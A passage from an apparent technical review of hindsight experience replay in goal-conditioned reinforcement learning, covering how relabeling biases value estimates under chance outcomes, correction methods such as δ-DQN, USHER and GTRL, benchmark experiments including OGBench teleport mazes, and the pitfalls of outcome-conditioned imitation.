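The goal affects how often an example comes up, through w, but no longer affects which next state the example contains. The average update therefore reduces the previous section's weighted loss, with the correct target for each s, a and x.

Blier and Ollivier need w to be positive everywhere to conclude that the true values are the only fixed point. They get this from the previous section's assumptions about commands, exploration and reachability, together with infinitely long episodes in which training can sample any step. The proof uses mutual reachability only to show that the agent visits every state under every commanded goal. Their uniqueness result covers only environments with finitely many states.

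In an irreversible environment, the frequency still splits into the same two factors, so the true values are still a fixed point, but they may not be the only one. The one-way door shows how this can mislead the agent even when nothing depends on chance. If HER relabels every transition, the table starts at 0, and the reward is −1 for each failed step, then in cell 4 with goal 2 the value of moving left settles at −1, which is correct. But the future rule never updates the value of stepping through the door for that goal, so that value stays at 0 instead of falling to −10, and stepping through looks better than moving left. The agent therefore walks through the door and can never reach its goal.

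Keeping some commanded goals fixes this, as long as the agent sometimes goes through the door while pursuing goal 2. Full reachability is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Training only needs to sample every combination whose value can influence a decision.

### Exact goals in a continuous space

Positions on a table form a continuous space, where the chance of hitting any exact point is usually zero. Schramm and colleagues use this to prove a more favorable result for a modified version of HER. Their critic receives both the commanded goal g, which determines how the agent acts, and the goal x, which determines the reward. The agent chooses its actions using the values for x = g.

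If the achieved goals have a continuous distribution, a replacement goal almost never equals the commanded one. An example with x = g has then almost certainly kept its commanded goal. HER keeps that goal with probability 1/(k + 1) regardless of the outcome, so the ratio in Proposition 1 is [1/(k + 1)] / [1/(k + 1)] = 1. The update target for x = g is therefore unbiased even if outcomes depend on chance.

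This result does not apply to the two-route example because G is a single discrete state. When an agent told to reach G succeeds, it reaches exactly G, and relabeling adds that success to the examples with x = g. For a continuous version, suppose the agent slides a puck toward a point G and succeeds if the puck stops within 1 cm of it, which happens in half the attempts. If the puck stops 4 mm away, the replacement goal is the point where it stopped. The examples for exactly G then contain equal numbers of successes and failures, which gives the correct value of 0.5. But at every point around G, relabeling supplies only successes.

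A critic that fits these data perfectly would output 0.5 at G and values close to 1 right next to it. Schramm and colleagues warn that such a jump may be hard for a neural network to represent, and that examples for other goals can influence its output at x = g. The estimate may stay biased until the amount of data is unacceptably large. A network that can't separate G from the points within 1 cm of it would average over all of them and return to 0.833.

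The result also depends on the second goal input. A standard HER critic receives only x, so it mixes episodes that aimed for x with episodes that aimed for another goal but reached x. If the designer commands goals from a continuous range, both kinds of episode contribute examples near x in some fixed proportion, and the bias remains.

### Removing the bias with δ-DQN

Plappert and colleagues put an unbiased version of HER on their 2018 list of research requests. They suggested importance sampling, which weights each example to correct for how over- or underrepresented it is. They expected the weights to make the updates "prohibitively" noisy.

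Blier and Ollivier's method uses no weights. They first observe that HER loses its bias if the replacement goal is always the state the agent is in before it acts, since the environment has not yet responded. That alone doesn't help with sparse rewards, because the agent learns only that it has reached a goal when it is already there. Their algorithm, δ-DQN, combines this immediate reward with a second goal that it picks independently of the episode.

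The derivation starts from a reward of 1 whenever the agent is within a small distance ε of the goal. As ε shrinks, the agent almost never receives the reward, so Blier and Ollivier divide it by λ(ε), the volume of the region around the goal. Let q be the rescaled value and ∂q its derivative with respect to the network's parameters. For a goal g, the Q-learning update is

∂q(s, a, g) · [ reward + γ max_b q(s′, b, g) − q(s, a, g) ].

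Now average over goals. The reward differs from zero only for goals within ε of φ(s), the goal the agent has achieved in state s. The volume of that region cancels the division by λ(ε), and in the limit the reward contributes exactly ∂q(s, a, φ(s)). The algorithm can compute this term directly instead of waiting for a rare success, which leaves

∂q(s, a, φ(s)) + ∂q(s, a, g) · [ γ max_b q(s′, b, g) − q(s, a, g) ].

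δ-DQN draws g without using s′, so the next states keep their true probabilities. When the values are stored in a table and the learning rate is η, each transition raises the entry for the current state's own goal by η and moves the entry for one random goal toward γ times the best value in the next state.

We can check this with the freeze action, using γ = 0.9. With 100 possible goals, q is 100 times the ordinary value Q. Each visit by an agent frozen at x raises the entry for x by η, and on one visit in 100 the random goal is also x, which lowers the entry by 0.1ηq. The two balance at q = 1,000, or Q = 10, which is the correct 1/(1 − γ). A jump lands on x once in 100 times, so its entry settles at 0.9 · 1,000/100 = 9, or Q = 0.09, which is the true value. HER's estimate, using the 80.2% from before, would be about 7.2.

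However, δ-DQN learns slowly away from the goal. It quickly learns that being at x is good for goal x, but it updates earlier states with this information only when the randomly chosen goal happens to be x. HER chooses goals that suit the episode, and Blier and Ollivier see no obvious way to do this in δ-DQN without bringing the bias back. q is also difficult for a network to learn because it has to be huge near the goal and tiny elsewhere. δ-DQN failed on a robot pushing task that HER solves.

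### Removing the bias with USHER's weights

Schramm and colleagues return to importance sampling. The natural weight is the inverse of the ratio in Proposition 1, but it doesn't work by itself because weights can't restore failures that are missing from the data. If nobody commands G in the two-route example, every example for G is a success, with a weight of 0.5. The loss 0.5 · (Q − 1)² is lowest at Q = 1, the same as without the weight.

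USHER therefore adds goals that it draws uniformly from the whole goal space, without regard to the outcome. Suppose these make up a share α of the examples for goal x, and relabeling supplies the rest. Leaving g and T out of the notation, the next states then follow the distribution

α P(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a, x).

By Proposition 1, this equals P(s′ | s, a) · [α + (1 − α) P(x | s′)/P(x | s, a)]. The weight that cancels the bracket is

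W = P(x | s, a) / [ α P(x | s, a) + (1 − α) P(x | s′) ].

In the two-route example with α = 0.5, half of the examples for G are uniform and contain as many successes as failures. The other half are relabeled and contain only successes, so 75% of all the examples are successes and 25% are failures. The weights are 0.5/(0.25 + 0.5) = 2/3 for a success and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for a failure. Successes and failures then each have a total weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5, which is correct.

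This calculation fixes one goal and takes α as the share of that goal's own examples. In training, uniform draws and relabeling rarely pick a given goal equally often, so the true share differs from α. The weights then cancel the bias exactly only if they account for the difference.

The agent doesn't know the probabilities in W, so USHER estimates them with a second output of the critic network. With T steps left, the future rule picks the next state with probability 1/T, and otherwise picks one of the states after that. The probability of x at s is therefore a weighted average of the probability that the next state s′ is x and the corresponding probability at s′. This recursion lets the network learn the probability from single transitions, much as it learns Q.

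USHER has several costs:

- **A known goal space.** The algorithm must be able to draw goals uniformly. That is easy for positions on a table, but harder if the goals are images or sentences, most of which describe nothing the agent could achieve.
- **Computation.** Each update needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER.
- **Full observation.** The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Wind that stays constant through an episode but isn't part of the state breaks this assumption.
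- **Large weights.** With α = 0.01, a failure in the two-route example needs a weight of 100.

To limit the noise from large weights, Schramm and colleagues clip them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c, where c is a setting of the algorithm, not the share of commands above. They report the best performance with c around 0.3 and negligible bias from clipping above 1 in most of their environments. If nobody commanded G, the two-route example would be an exception. With α = 0.01, capping the failures' weight at 2 would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.98. In practice, the commanded goals that HER keeps also supply failures, and the agent acts on the values for those goals.

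USHER's weights each cover only one step. Weights that cover a whole episode are products of many ratios, and they do show the noise that Plappert and colleagues feared. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels the instructions given to robot policies that take images and text as input. Correcting exactly for the new instruction requires multiplying the ratios of action probabilities over all steps so far. The median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and about one product in six was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

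Sampling goals uniformly also brings unreached goals into training, but the theory doesn't cover them. If the agent can't reach x from s, both P(x | s, a) and P(x | s′) are zero, so W is 0/0, which is undefined. The network will still return some ratio of two very small numbers. δ-DQN doesn't use this ratio, and its values for these goals decay toward zero.

### The dispute over BHER

Bai, Wang and colleagues tried to correct HER with importance weights before USHER did. Their method, bias-corrected HER (BHER), first appeared in 2021 and is described in *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They too argue that replacement goals change the likelihood of the sampled transitions and so bias the learning objective, and they report that BHER outperformed several other methods on robot tasks.

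Schramm and colleagues agree that the bias exists but believe the derivation of the correction is wrong. According to them, the proof assumes that the probability of a transition doesn't depend on the goal, so that P(s′ | s, a, x) = P(s′ | s, a). This is false for a replacement goal, because HER takes that goal from the states that follow s′. The two-route example is a counterexample, because the risky action succeeds with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.833 among the examples with goal G.

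If Schramm and colleagues describe the proof correctly, their objection defeats it, because the assumption rules out the effect that BHER is meant to correct. The objection doesn't apply to the reported performance on robot tasks, where BHER's weights might help for some other reason. It seems to have had some influence. In their review of earlier work in *GTRL* (September 2026), Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues credit USHER with removing the bias and don't mention BHER.

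### Lucky routes and short futures

GTRL also offers a weight that takes less computation. It is one of a family of methods that learn from a fixed dataset and estimate the value of a long route by multiplying the values of two shorter ones. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the basic rule overestimates values when outcomes depend on chance, because it treats every recorded transition as one the agent can repeat at will. The estimate converges to γᵈ, where d is the number of steps the agent would need if every random outcome were favorable.

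In the paper's example, an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but the rule gives 0.980, as if the agent always landed in A. This error is more severe than hindsight bias. In the two-route example, the rule would give the risky action the same value as a certain one-step success, even if G were the commanded goal in every episode. More data doesn't reduce the error. GTRL adds an ordinary one-step target, which averages over next states, and uses it to train on goals from the whole dataset as well as from the same episode.

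Goals from the same episode still carry hindsight bias. GTRL weights them by

h = Q(s, a, g) / [γ V(s′, g)],

where V(s′, g) is the value of being in s′ with goal g. The formula follows from how GTRL picks goals. States that come sooner are more likely, and their probability falls off with the same γ that discounts the reward. The chance of picking g after s′ is then V(s′, g) times a factor that depends only on g, and this factor cancels in the ratio. What remains is the average chance over all possible next states, divided by the chance after the one that occurred. In the example, h is about 0.96 after A and 1.05 after B. In a deterministic environment, h is always 1.

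The critic already supplies both values, so the weight needs only one more evaluation and no extra network, whereas USHER has to learn a separate estimate of future goals. But Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that h inherits the critic's errors, and a critic that overvalues a gamble will compute a weight close to 1 for its successes. h also cannot restore missing failures. If one of the possible next states has no route to the goal, episodes that enter that state never reach the goal afterward, so only goals drawn from the rest of the dataset can supply the failures.

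Both USHER and GTRL correct critics that use relabeled goals in Q-learning or a similar method. The contrastive critic of the previous section doesn't have this problem, because it learns how often a goal follows a state and action, P(x | s, a), rather than which next state belongs with a given goal. For the risky action, half the positive examples have goal G and half have the trap, which is the correct split.

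*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method has a different weakness if failure ends the episode early. Suppose a walking robot falls L steps after some action. With a discount of γ, those L steps account for only 1 − γᴸ of the future that the critic should count, and the fall removes the rest. The standard method picks its positive goal from the L surviving states as if they were the whole future, which inflates their weight by a factor of 1/(1 − γᴸ). For γ = 0.99, that factor is about 10.5 if the robot falls after 10 steps and 1.007 if it falls after 500. A robot that lunges across the goal and falls can therefore look as successful as one that arrives and stays upright.

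Li and colleagues prove that the resulting values are never too low. To correct the values, they weight each example by 1 − γᴸ and train a small network to predict how much of the future an action preserves. They add the logarithm of that prediction to the critic's score when the policy chooses an action. The error comes from discarding the time after a fall, so it occurs even when the fall is certain and is therefore separate from hindsight bias. Versions of HER that add up rewards over several steps have an off-policy error, which is also separate from hindsight bias and arises because the old actions may not suit the new goal.

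## Experiments in environments with chance outcomes

A biased value estimate does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Researchers have tested whether it does by training HER agents in environments where a seemingly good action sometimes fails, and comparing them with agents trained by unbiased methods.

### Gambles with no second chance

The simplest test, by Schramm and colleagues, uses a grid small enough to store the values in a table. A robot has to reach a goal cell, and the short path crosses an area with a 75% chance of disabling it. A longer path avoids the risk and has a higher expected reward. Over 1,000 episodes of 30 steps each, with k = 8, ordinary Q-learning and USHER learned the correct values and took the long path. HER overestimated the value of the short path and took it.

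The formula for the two-route example suggests how large the error could be. If the goal stays the same in every episode, relabeling multiplies the odds of success by at most 9, which could raise them from 1:3 to 3:1 and make a 25% chance look like 75%. With the discount factor used, 0.825, and a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent that knew the true chance should walk up to seven extra steps to avoid the danger, while an agent that believed the chance was 75% should walk at most one.

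Blier and Ollivier also tested the freeze action, which moves the agent to a random place and keeps it there, on a torus, a continuous space where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. The other actions each move the agent a short way along one axis, with random noise added. On a torus with four axes and the freeze action, HER failed to learn, while δ-DQN and Q-learning without relabeling both succeeded. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failure, because they chose HER's learning rate and reward scale from 49 combinations before running five seeds. The result shows that a continuous goal space does not by itself prevent this failure in a standard HER critic, which receives only one goal.

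Schramm and colleagues repeated the test with episodes of 50 steps instead of 200. Their HER agent always froze, and USHER learned a successful policy. DDPG without relabeling now had trouble exploring, perhaps because the episodes were shorter.

In another experiment, a simulated car was trained to pass a traffic light. The light started on a random color and cycled through one second of green, one of yellow and four of red. The HER agent ran the red light, while the USHER agent waited and reached its goal more often.

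### Noise that the agent can correct

The torus has random noise even without the freeze action, yet HER learned faster there than any other method Blier and Ollivier tested. With six axes, Q-learning without relabeling could no longer learn. Above 15 axes, δ-DQN also failed, but HER still worked.

This is probably because the agent can correct a small random push on its next step. Being able to recover also changes the best choice in the two-route example. If a failed gamble returns the agent to the start instead of trapping it, the agent can keep trying, and the true value V of gambling satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 · V, which gives V ≈ 0.91. That is more than the 0.729 of the safe route, so gambling is now the right choice. The noise on the torus is also the same for every action, so there is no especially risky action for relabeling to favor.

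Only one experiment, by Schramm and colleagues, varied the amount of chance. A simulated car drove around walls while random noise disturbed its actions. HER performed well when the noise was low, but it increasingly overestimated its values as the noise rose. USHER lost much less performance than HER at high noise. Schramm and colleagues plotted these results as curves over five training runs, so it is hard to say at what noise level the bias begins to matter.

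### The price of an unbiased method

δ-DQN has no hindsight bias, but its updates vary a great deal from one sample to the next. On the torus, its best learning rate was 10⁻⁵, against 3 × 10⁻⁴ for HER, which suggests that it needed far smaller steps to stay stable. It learned to move a robot's gripper to a target but not to push a cube. The arm often pushed the cube by accident, so Blier and Ollivier ruled out a lack of exploration as the cause.

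Schramm and colleagues report this instability in their own trials of the method. The update always raises the value for the goal the agent has just achieved, but it lowers values only at goals drawn separately. The value at an achieved goal therefore kept growing until a separately drawn goal happened to land close by, then crashed to zero and began to grow again.

USHER avoids this problem. On OpenAI's simulated reaching, pushing and sliding tasks, it matched HER. These tasks are deterministic, so there was no hindsight bias to remove, and the comparison shows only that the correction did not visibly hurt performance. On the reaching task, USHER clearly outperformed both DDPG without relabeling and the DDPG version of δ-DQN. The paper's main text sets α, the share of uniformly drawn goals in the value updates, to 0.01, but its appendix gives 0.1, so anyone repeating the work will have to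 choose a value.

### Robots in wind and on rough ground

In the least artificial of these tests, a simulated robot arm on a mobile base throws a ball at a randomly placed target, and in half of the episodes wind can blow the ball off course. HER and USHER improved at the same rate at first, but HER leveled off at a 55% success rate while USHER reached 75%. A robot that always hit the target in still air and always missed in wind would score 50%, which is close to HER's rate, though HER's robot may have failed in other ways.

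USHER underestimated its own reward on this task, probably because the proof assumes full observation and the state doesn't include the wind. The method still worked better than HER, so it can be useful even when this assumption doesn't hold.

In the last test, a wheeled robot can take a fast route through a high-friction zone that sometimes blocks its way. Both agents tried the fast route first. When it was blocked, the HER agent kept driving into the obstacle, while the USHER agent hit it once and then went around. In simulation, HER succeeded about 50% of the time and USHER nearly 100%. On a physical robot, HER reached 4 of 10 goals and USHER 6 of 10. Both always succeeded when nothing blocked the route.

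The hardware result adds little evidence, because two policies that each succeed half the time would differ by two or more successes in ten trials about half the time. The physical robot also replayed actions recorded in simulation, so it could not react to what it hit. The trial therefore tested how well recorded motions carry over to real wheels and floors. The simulated gap is much larger, but Schramm and colleagues exclude this environment and the grid from their statement that each result comes from five training runs.

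### What ARCHER means by bias

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, use the term "hindsight bias" for a different error. HER replays a stored action as if the agent had chosen it for the new goal, but the policy network would probably have chosen a different action for that goal. Lanka and Wu argue that HER therefore overestimates the probability of the replayed action. They mean the probability that the policy picks an action, whereas Blier and Ollivier are concerned with the probability that an action has a given result.

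ARCHER's remedy is to make the policy more likely to choose the replayed action. It multiplies ordinary rewards by one number and relabeled rewards by another, so that relabeled transitions always earn more. With rewards of 1 and 0, a relabeled success might count as 2; with rewards of −1 and 0, a relabeled failure might count as −0.5. The higher rewards raise the value of the replayed action.

Lanka and Wu tested ARCHER with DDPG on two simulated tasks. In one, a two-joint arm places its tip on a target. In the other, a similar arm flicks a spinner so that the spinner's tip stops at a target. Across five seeds, ARCHER learned faster than HER, and the opposite weighting learned more slowly. The pattern held for both reward scales, larger targets, and both the final and future rules. In some experiments, HER caught up later in training.

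Neither task adds randomness to the results of actions, so the gain can't come from removing the bias that Blier and Ollivier describe. Q-learning is an off-policy method, so the replayed action doesn't have to be one the policy would choose. But a neural network trained on actions far from its own policy can still make larger errors, and ARCHER may reduce those.

In the two-route example, ARCHER would not correct the bias that chance creates. Suppose k = 4, G is the commanded goal in every episode, and relabeled successes earn 2 instead of 1. For both routes, four-fifths of the arrivals at G are relabeled, so the average reward for arriving is 1.8. The estimate for the gamble rises from 0.833 to 1.5 and the estimate for the safe route from 0.729 to 1.31, so the agent still chooses the gamble.

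With rewards of −1 and 0, whether ARCHER reverses HER's choice of the gamble depends on the weights. HER values the gamble at −1.67 and the safe route at −2.71, but the gamble is really worth −5. All the failures left in the data for G kept their commanded goal, so they carry ARCHER's heavier penalty. The strongest weighting Lanka and Wu tried doubles ordinary penalties and halves relabeled ones. It would change the estimates to −3.33 for the gamble and −3.09 for the safe route, which narrowly reverses the choice. The milder weightings they tried would not reverse it. ARCHER can thus offset the error by luck, but it has no way to calculate how much offset a given gamble needs.

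### Goals that were already achieved

*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) addresses a third kind of error, which occurs when a robot never touches the object it should move. Relabeling then counts every action as a success at leaving the object in place. Manela and Biess call these transitions misleading samples. Their filter discards a transition if the state before the action already satisfied the replacement goal.

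The experiments used three throwing tasks, one with a simple hand, one with a wall between the hand and the target, and one with a jointed robot arm. Over 15 runs of each task, HER's success rate stayed close to zero. Filtering raised the success rate on all three tasks, and a second technique, which favors replacement goals that are likely to help with the intended ones, raised it further.

The filter also changed which goals the agent trained on. Without it, HER filled much of its training data with balls lying on the floor. Manela and Biess measured the gap between the training goals and the target distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Filtering alone reduced the divergence from 2.03 to 0.34 for the hand, from 5.06 to 0.96 for the hand with a wall, and from 2.32 to 0.86 for the arm.

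The unfiltered agents usually had higher value estimates at the start of an episode than the filtered agents, even though they performed worse. This kind of overestimation resembles the bias that chance creates, but it has a different source and can occur without randomness. It would do little harm if the values were stored in a table, because the misleading transitions only update entries for goals the agent has already achieved. A neural network, however, can generalize the high values to goals the agent hasn't achieved.

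The filter would not help in the two-route example. When a gamble ends in the trap, relabeling makes the trap the new goal. The agent was not in the trap before it gambled, so the filter keeps the transition. The examples for G would still contain 50 successes and 10 failures. Manela and Biess point out that ARCHER changes the rewards of all relabeled transitions, whether or not they are misleading.

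### Lucky teleports in OGBench

The tests so far compare a few methods on tasks that the methods' inventors built. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared benchmark for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. The datasets contain no commanded goals, so the training goals have to come from the recorded states.

One maze tests whether a method is too optimistic about chance outcomes. It is the same size as the deterministic "large" maze but contains black holes. An agent that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes at random, one of which is in a dead end. Park and colleagues intended the agent to learn to avoid the black holes.

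They tested six algorithms:

- **GCBC** copies the actions in the dataset.
- **GCIVL** learns a value for each state and goal, using a loss that leans toward the better outcomes in the data.
- **GCIQL** is similar but also learns values for actions.
- **QRL** learns a distance between states that may differ in the two directions.
- **CRL** is the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues.
- **HIQL** uses GCIVL's value function to pick intermediate states and to move toward them.

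The table gives success rates in percent, first for the large maze and then for the teleport maze. Each is an average over five goals and eight seeds. The agent is either a point or a four-legged "ant". The "navigate" data contain long journeys, and the "stitch" data contain only journeys of at most four cells, which the agent has to combine.

| Algorithm | Point, navigate | Point, stitch | Ant, navigate | Ant, stitch |
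|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 29 → 25 | 7 → 31 | 24 → 26 | 3 → 31 |
| GCIVL | 45 → 45 | 12 → 44 | 16 → 39 | 18 → 39 |
| GCIQL | 34 → 24 | 31 → 25 | 34 → 35 | 7 → 17 |
| QRL | 86 → 4 | 84 → 9 | 75 → 35 | 18 → 24 |
| CRL | 39 → 24 | 0 → 4 | 83 → 53 | 11 → 31 |
| HIQL | 58 → 18 | 13 → 34 | 91 → 42 | 67 → 36 |

Park and colleagues conclude that methods without action values, such as QRL and HIQL, suffer more from chance because they are biased toward optimism. If black holes have led to three different places, QRL's distances must satisfy the triangle inequality for each recorded jump, so the distance from a black hole to the goal is at most one step more than the distance from the exit closest to the goal. GCIVL's loss has a similar flaw, because it doesn't distinguish good outcomes caused by a good action from those caused by luck. Action values help because a method can average over the results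 of each action before choosing the best one.

The scores only partly support this explanation. QRL and HIQL lose most of their success on the "navigate" data. CRL, which learns how often a goal follows an action, has the best score for the ant there, though it also falls by 30 points. But GCIVL has no action values either, and it beat GCIQL on all five teleport datasets in which the agent observes its position directly. If optimism about luck were the main factor, GCIQL should have scored higher. HIQL starts from the same kind of value function as GCIVL but often does worse in the teleport maze. It may be picking lucky exits as its intermediate states, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

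The mazes differ in more than chance. With "stitch" data, most algorithms did better on the teleport maze than on the large one. The exceptions were GCIQL and QRL with the point and HIQL with the ant. Black holes are probably useful shortcuts for an agent that can't plan a long route, since two of the three exits are not dead ends. A policy may therefore score high by entering black holes and often getting lucky, which is the behavior the maze was meant to penalize. Counting how often each agent entered a black hole would measure optimism more directly than its success rate.

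*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports scores for each of the five goals in the large maze with the point agent. They average about 48% for GCIVL and 34% for GCIQL, close to the "navigate" scores of Park and colleagues, but only about 7% for QRL, compared with 86% in OGBench. This maze is deterministic, so chance outcomes can't explain the gap. QRL's score must depend heavily on the implementation or its settings, which makes its fall from 86% to 4% in OGBench weaker evidence about the effect of chance than it appears.

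Researchers still test new methods on the teleport mazes. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) evaluates a policy-learning method on them and averages each score over 6,000 test episodes, but it takes its baseline scores from OGBench, so any weakness in those baselines carries over. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) tests a planner that uses the same kind of distance as QRL on the point version. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes point, ant and image-based versions, and adds a baseline designed to reduce overestimation when a method combines parts of different journeys. It describes the large maze as having "substantial stochasticity", which refers to the maze's many branching paths, not to random results of actions.

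None of the six OGBench algorithms is HER. Their errors in the teleport maze can come from hindsight bias, from the general optimism that Chowdhury and colleagues analyze, or from both, and the benchmark does not separate the two.

### How common such gambles are

The small environments show that hindsight bias can change an agent's behavior and that removing the bias can reverse the change. They can't show how often this happens, because their designers built the gamble into them. Schramm and colleagues compared HER with USHER in six environments with chance outcomes, and HER did worse in all six, at least at high noise. Those six are not a random sample of the tasks people use HER for. Plappert and colleagues, who worked with standard robot tasks, had not noticed the bias in practice.

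Park and colleagues argue that virtually every real environment is stochastic, because an agent never observes everything that affects the outcome. But hindsight bias will hurt performance much only if an action risks an outcome the agent can't undo and there is a safer way to reach the goal. A robot that pushes a box on a table can usually try again after a failed attempt, but one that throws a ball, carries a glass or drives through traffic often can't.

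Tasks that nobody designed to expose the bias would give a better estimate. Schramm and colleagues already measure the difference between the value an agent predicts at the start of an episode and the discounted reward it then collects. Researchers could easily record this difference for any HER agent. A large difference alone would not establish hindsight bias, because the misleading samples that Manela and Biess describe also inflate values. But if misleading samples had already been filtered out and USHER removed the difference on the same task, hindsight bias would be the most likely cause.

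## Theory and tests of agents that imitate relabeled trajectories

An agent can also learn from relabeled episodes without estimating values. If an episode ended in state x, its actions took the agent to x, so the agent can copy them the next time x is its goal. This method, called outcome-conditioned imitation, trains a policy to copy the actions of past episodes, given the outcome each episode reached. It avoids the unstable updates of Q-learning, but it introduces a different error when outcomes depend on chance.

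### Goal-conditioned supervised learning

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used version called goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which repeats three steps.

1. Command a goal and run the current policy for T steps.
2. Relabel the episode. For every pair of times t and t + h, store the example (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊ₕ, h), which treats aₜ as the right action in state sₜ when the goal is sₜ₊ₕ and h steps remain.
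3. Train the policy to make the stored actions as likely as possible, by maximizing the average of log π(a | s, g, h) over all examples collected so far.

A 50-step episode yields 1,225 examples. GCSL needs no reward function, and the commanded goal affects training only through the states and actions it leads to. An attempt succeeds if the agent is at the goal on the last step, with no credit for arriving early. This criterion matters because a roundabout path is a good demonstration of how to reach a state, even though it is a poor one of how to get there quickly.

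In a deterministic environment, every action the policy copies leaves the goal within reach, because the policy copies an action for goal g with h steps left only if some episode took that action and reached g exactly h steps later. The agent therefore reaches the goal if it keeps copying. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in this setting, if the data cover all actions and the policy is within ε of the best imitator, its success probability is less than εT below the optimum.

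For other environments, they prove only a lower bound,

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J is the probability of success, J_GCSL is the imitation objective, C is a constant, and α is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With T = 50, an α of 0.01 subtracts 0.98 from the bound. Raising the lower bound doesn't necessarily raise J, so the policy can get worse without contradicting the theorem.

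### What the imitator learns

Let β(a | s) be the share of visits to s on which the agent took action a, pooled over all commanded goals. Let P(g | s, a) be the probability that g followed, and P(g | s) its average over actions. By Bayes' rule, a perfect imitator learns

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The imitating policy weights each action by how often the agent took it multiplied by how often it led to the goal. If the agent took two actions equally often but one succeeded half as often, that action gets half the weight, although an optimal policy would never choose it. If the agent took the worse action more than twice as often as the better one, the imitating policy also chooses it more often.

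Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that P(g | s, a) is a Q-value for a suitable reward, the value of taking action a and then following the pooled policy β. They split each round of training into an averaging step, which merges the policies for all the goals into β, and an improvement step, which reweights β by the Q-values. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as β for every goal. But the agent was using a separate policy for each goal, not β, and averaging those policies can reduce performance by more than reweighting improves it.

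### The two-route example over several rounds

The two-route example shows how this happens. A gamble ends in G or the trap, X, with equal probability. Suppose episodes last four steps, which is long enough for either route, and an agent that reaches G early waits there. The designer commands G and X equally often, as might happen if the agent is meant to learn to reach every state. After each round, the agent relabels its episodes with their final states and retrains on only the new data.

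The agent starts by gambling half the time, whichever goal it is given. In 100 episodes, it gambles 50 times, ending in G 25 times and in X 25 times. It takes the safe route to G in the other 50. Of the 75 episodes that end in G, 25 began with a gamble, so the new policy gambles with probability 1/3 when the goal is G. Every episode that ends in X began with a gamble, so the new policy always gambles when the goal is X.

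In the next round, the agent gambles in a third of the episodes with goal G and in all of those with goal X, or two-thirds overall. In general, if m is the overall share of gambles, m/2 of all episodes reach G by luck and 1 − m reach it safely, so the next policy gambles for G with probability

(m/2) / (m/2 + 1 − m) = m/(2 − m).

For m = 2/3 this is 1/2, and the next round gives 3/5. After n rounds the probability is n/(n + 2), which tends to 1. The table compares this with an agent that receives only the command G.

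| Rounds of training | Gambles for G, both goals commanded | Success at G | Gambles for G, only G commanded | Success at G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 75% | 1/2 | 75% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 83% | 1/3 | 83% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% | 1/5 | 90% |
| 3 | 3/5 | 70% | 1/9 | 94% |
| 10 | 5/6 | 58% | 1/1025 | over 99.9% |

With both commands, the success rate rises once, from 3/4 to 5/6, and then falls toward 1/2, even though one route always reaches G. Even the best possible policy declines in this way. An agent that always takes the safe route for G and always gambles for X still gambles in half of its episodes, so one round of training gives it the same 1/3 chance of gambling when commanded to reach G. GCSL also trains on older episodes, which slows the decline but does not change the limit.

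If the agent only ever receives the command G, half of its gambles end in X and drop out of the examples for G, and no other commands replace them, so the odds of gambling halve in every round. If a share c of the commands is G and the rest are X, the probability of gambling when commanded to reach G settles at 1/c − 1 when c is above one-half, and at 1 otherwise. Even with 90% of the commands for G, the agent still gambles in one of every nine attempts at G.

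Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point more generally. When only one outcome is commanded, there is no averaging step, and repeating the procedure with exact updates finds the optimal policy for that outcome. This special case is common in practice. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies the method of collecting attempts and imitating only the successful ones. Language-model developers use this method when they fine-tune a model on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. Success is then the only outcome commanded, so no other goal influences the policy.

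### How the error differs from hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes Q-learning misjudge the environment. With G as the only command and k = 4, HER behaves as if the gamble worked 83% of the time. An imitator correctly learns that a third of the first-round episodes that reached G began with a gamble. Its mistake is to gamble at that same rate, which measures how often successful agents gambled rather than how often gambling succeeds.

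With G as the only command, this HER agent therefore keeps choosing the gamble, while the imitator abandons it within a few rounds. Q-learning with correct values takes the safe route whatever the mix of commands, because it compares the actions' values and ignores how often the agent took each action. The two errors also need different corrections. USHER reweights examples to restore the true frequencies of the next states, whereas correcting an imitator requires canceling the frequencies of its own past actions.

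### Proofs that imitation can make a policy worse

Eysenbach and colleagues prove by example that imitation can miss the best policy and can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and that repeated imitation can make the policy worse each round. Their example has one state and two equally frequent tasks, and a single round lowers the average reward by about 13%. Unlimited data and a perfect network wouldn't prevent this drop, because it comes from the distribution that the policy imitates.

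The damage depends on whether agents with different goals visit the same states and act differently there. If they visit different states, their actions aren't averaged. If they visit the same states and take similar actions, pooling may help by reducing noise. In a small navigation task with two goals, Eysenbach and colleagues commanded one goal nine times as often as the other and computed every update exactly. The agent learned a nearly optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one, because the pooled actions mostly led toward the common goal.

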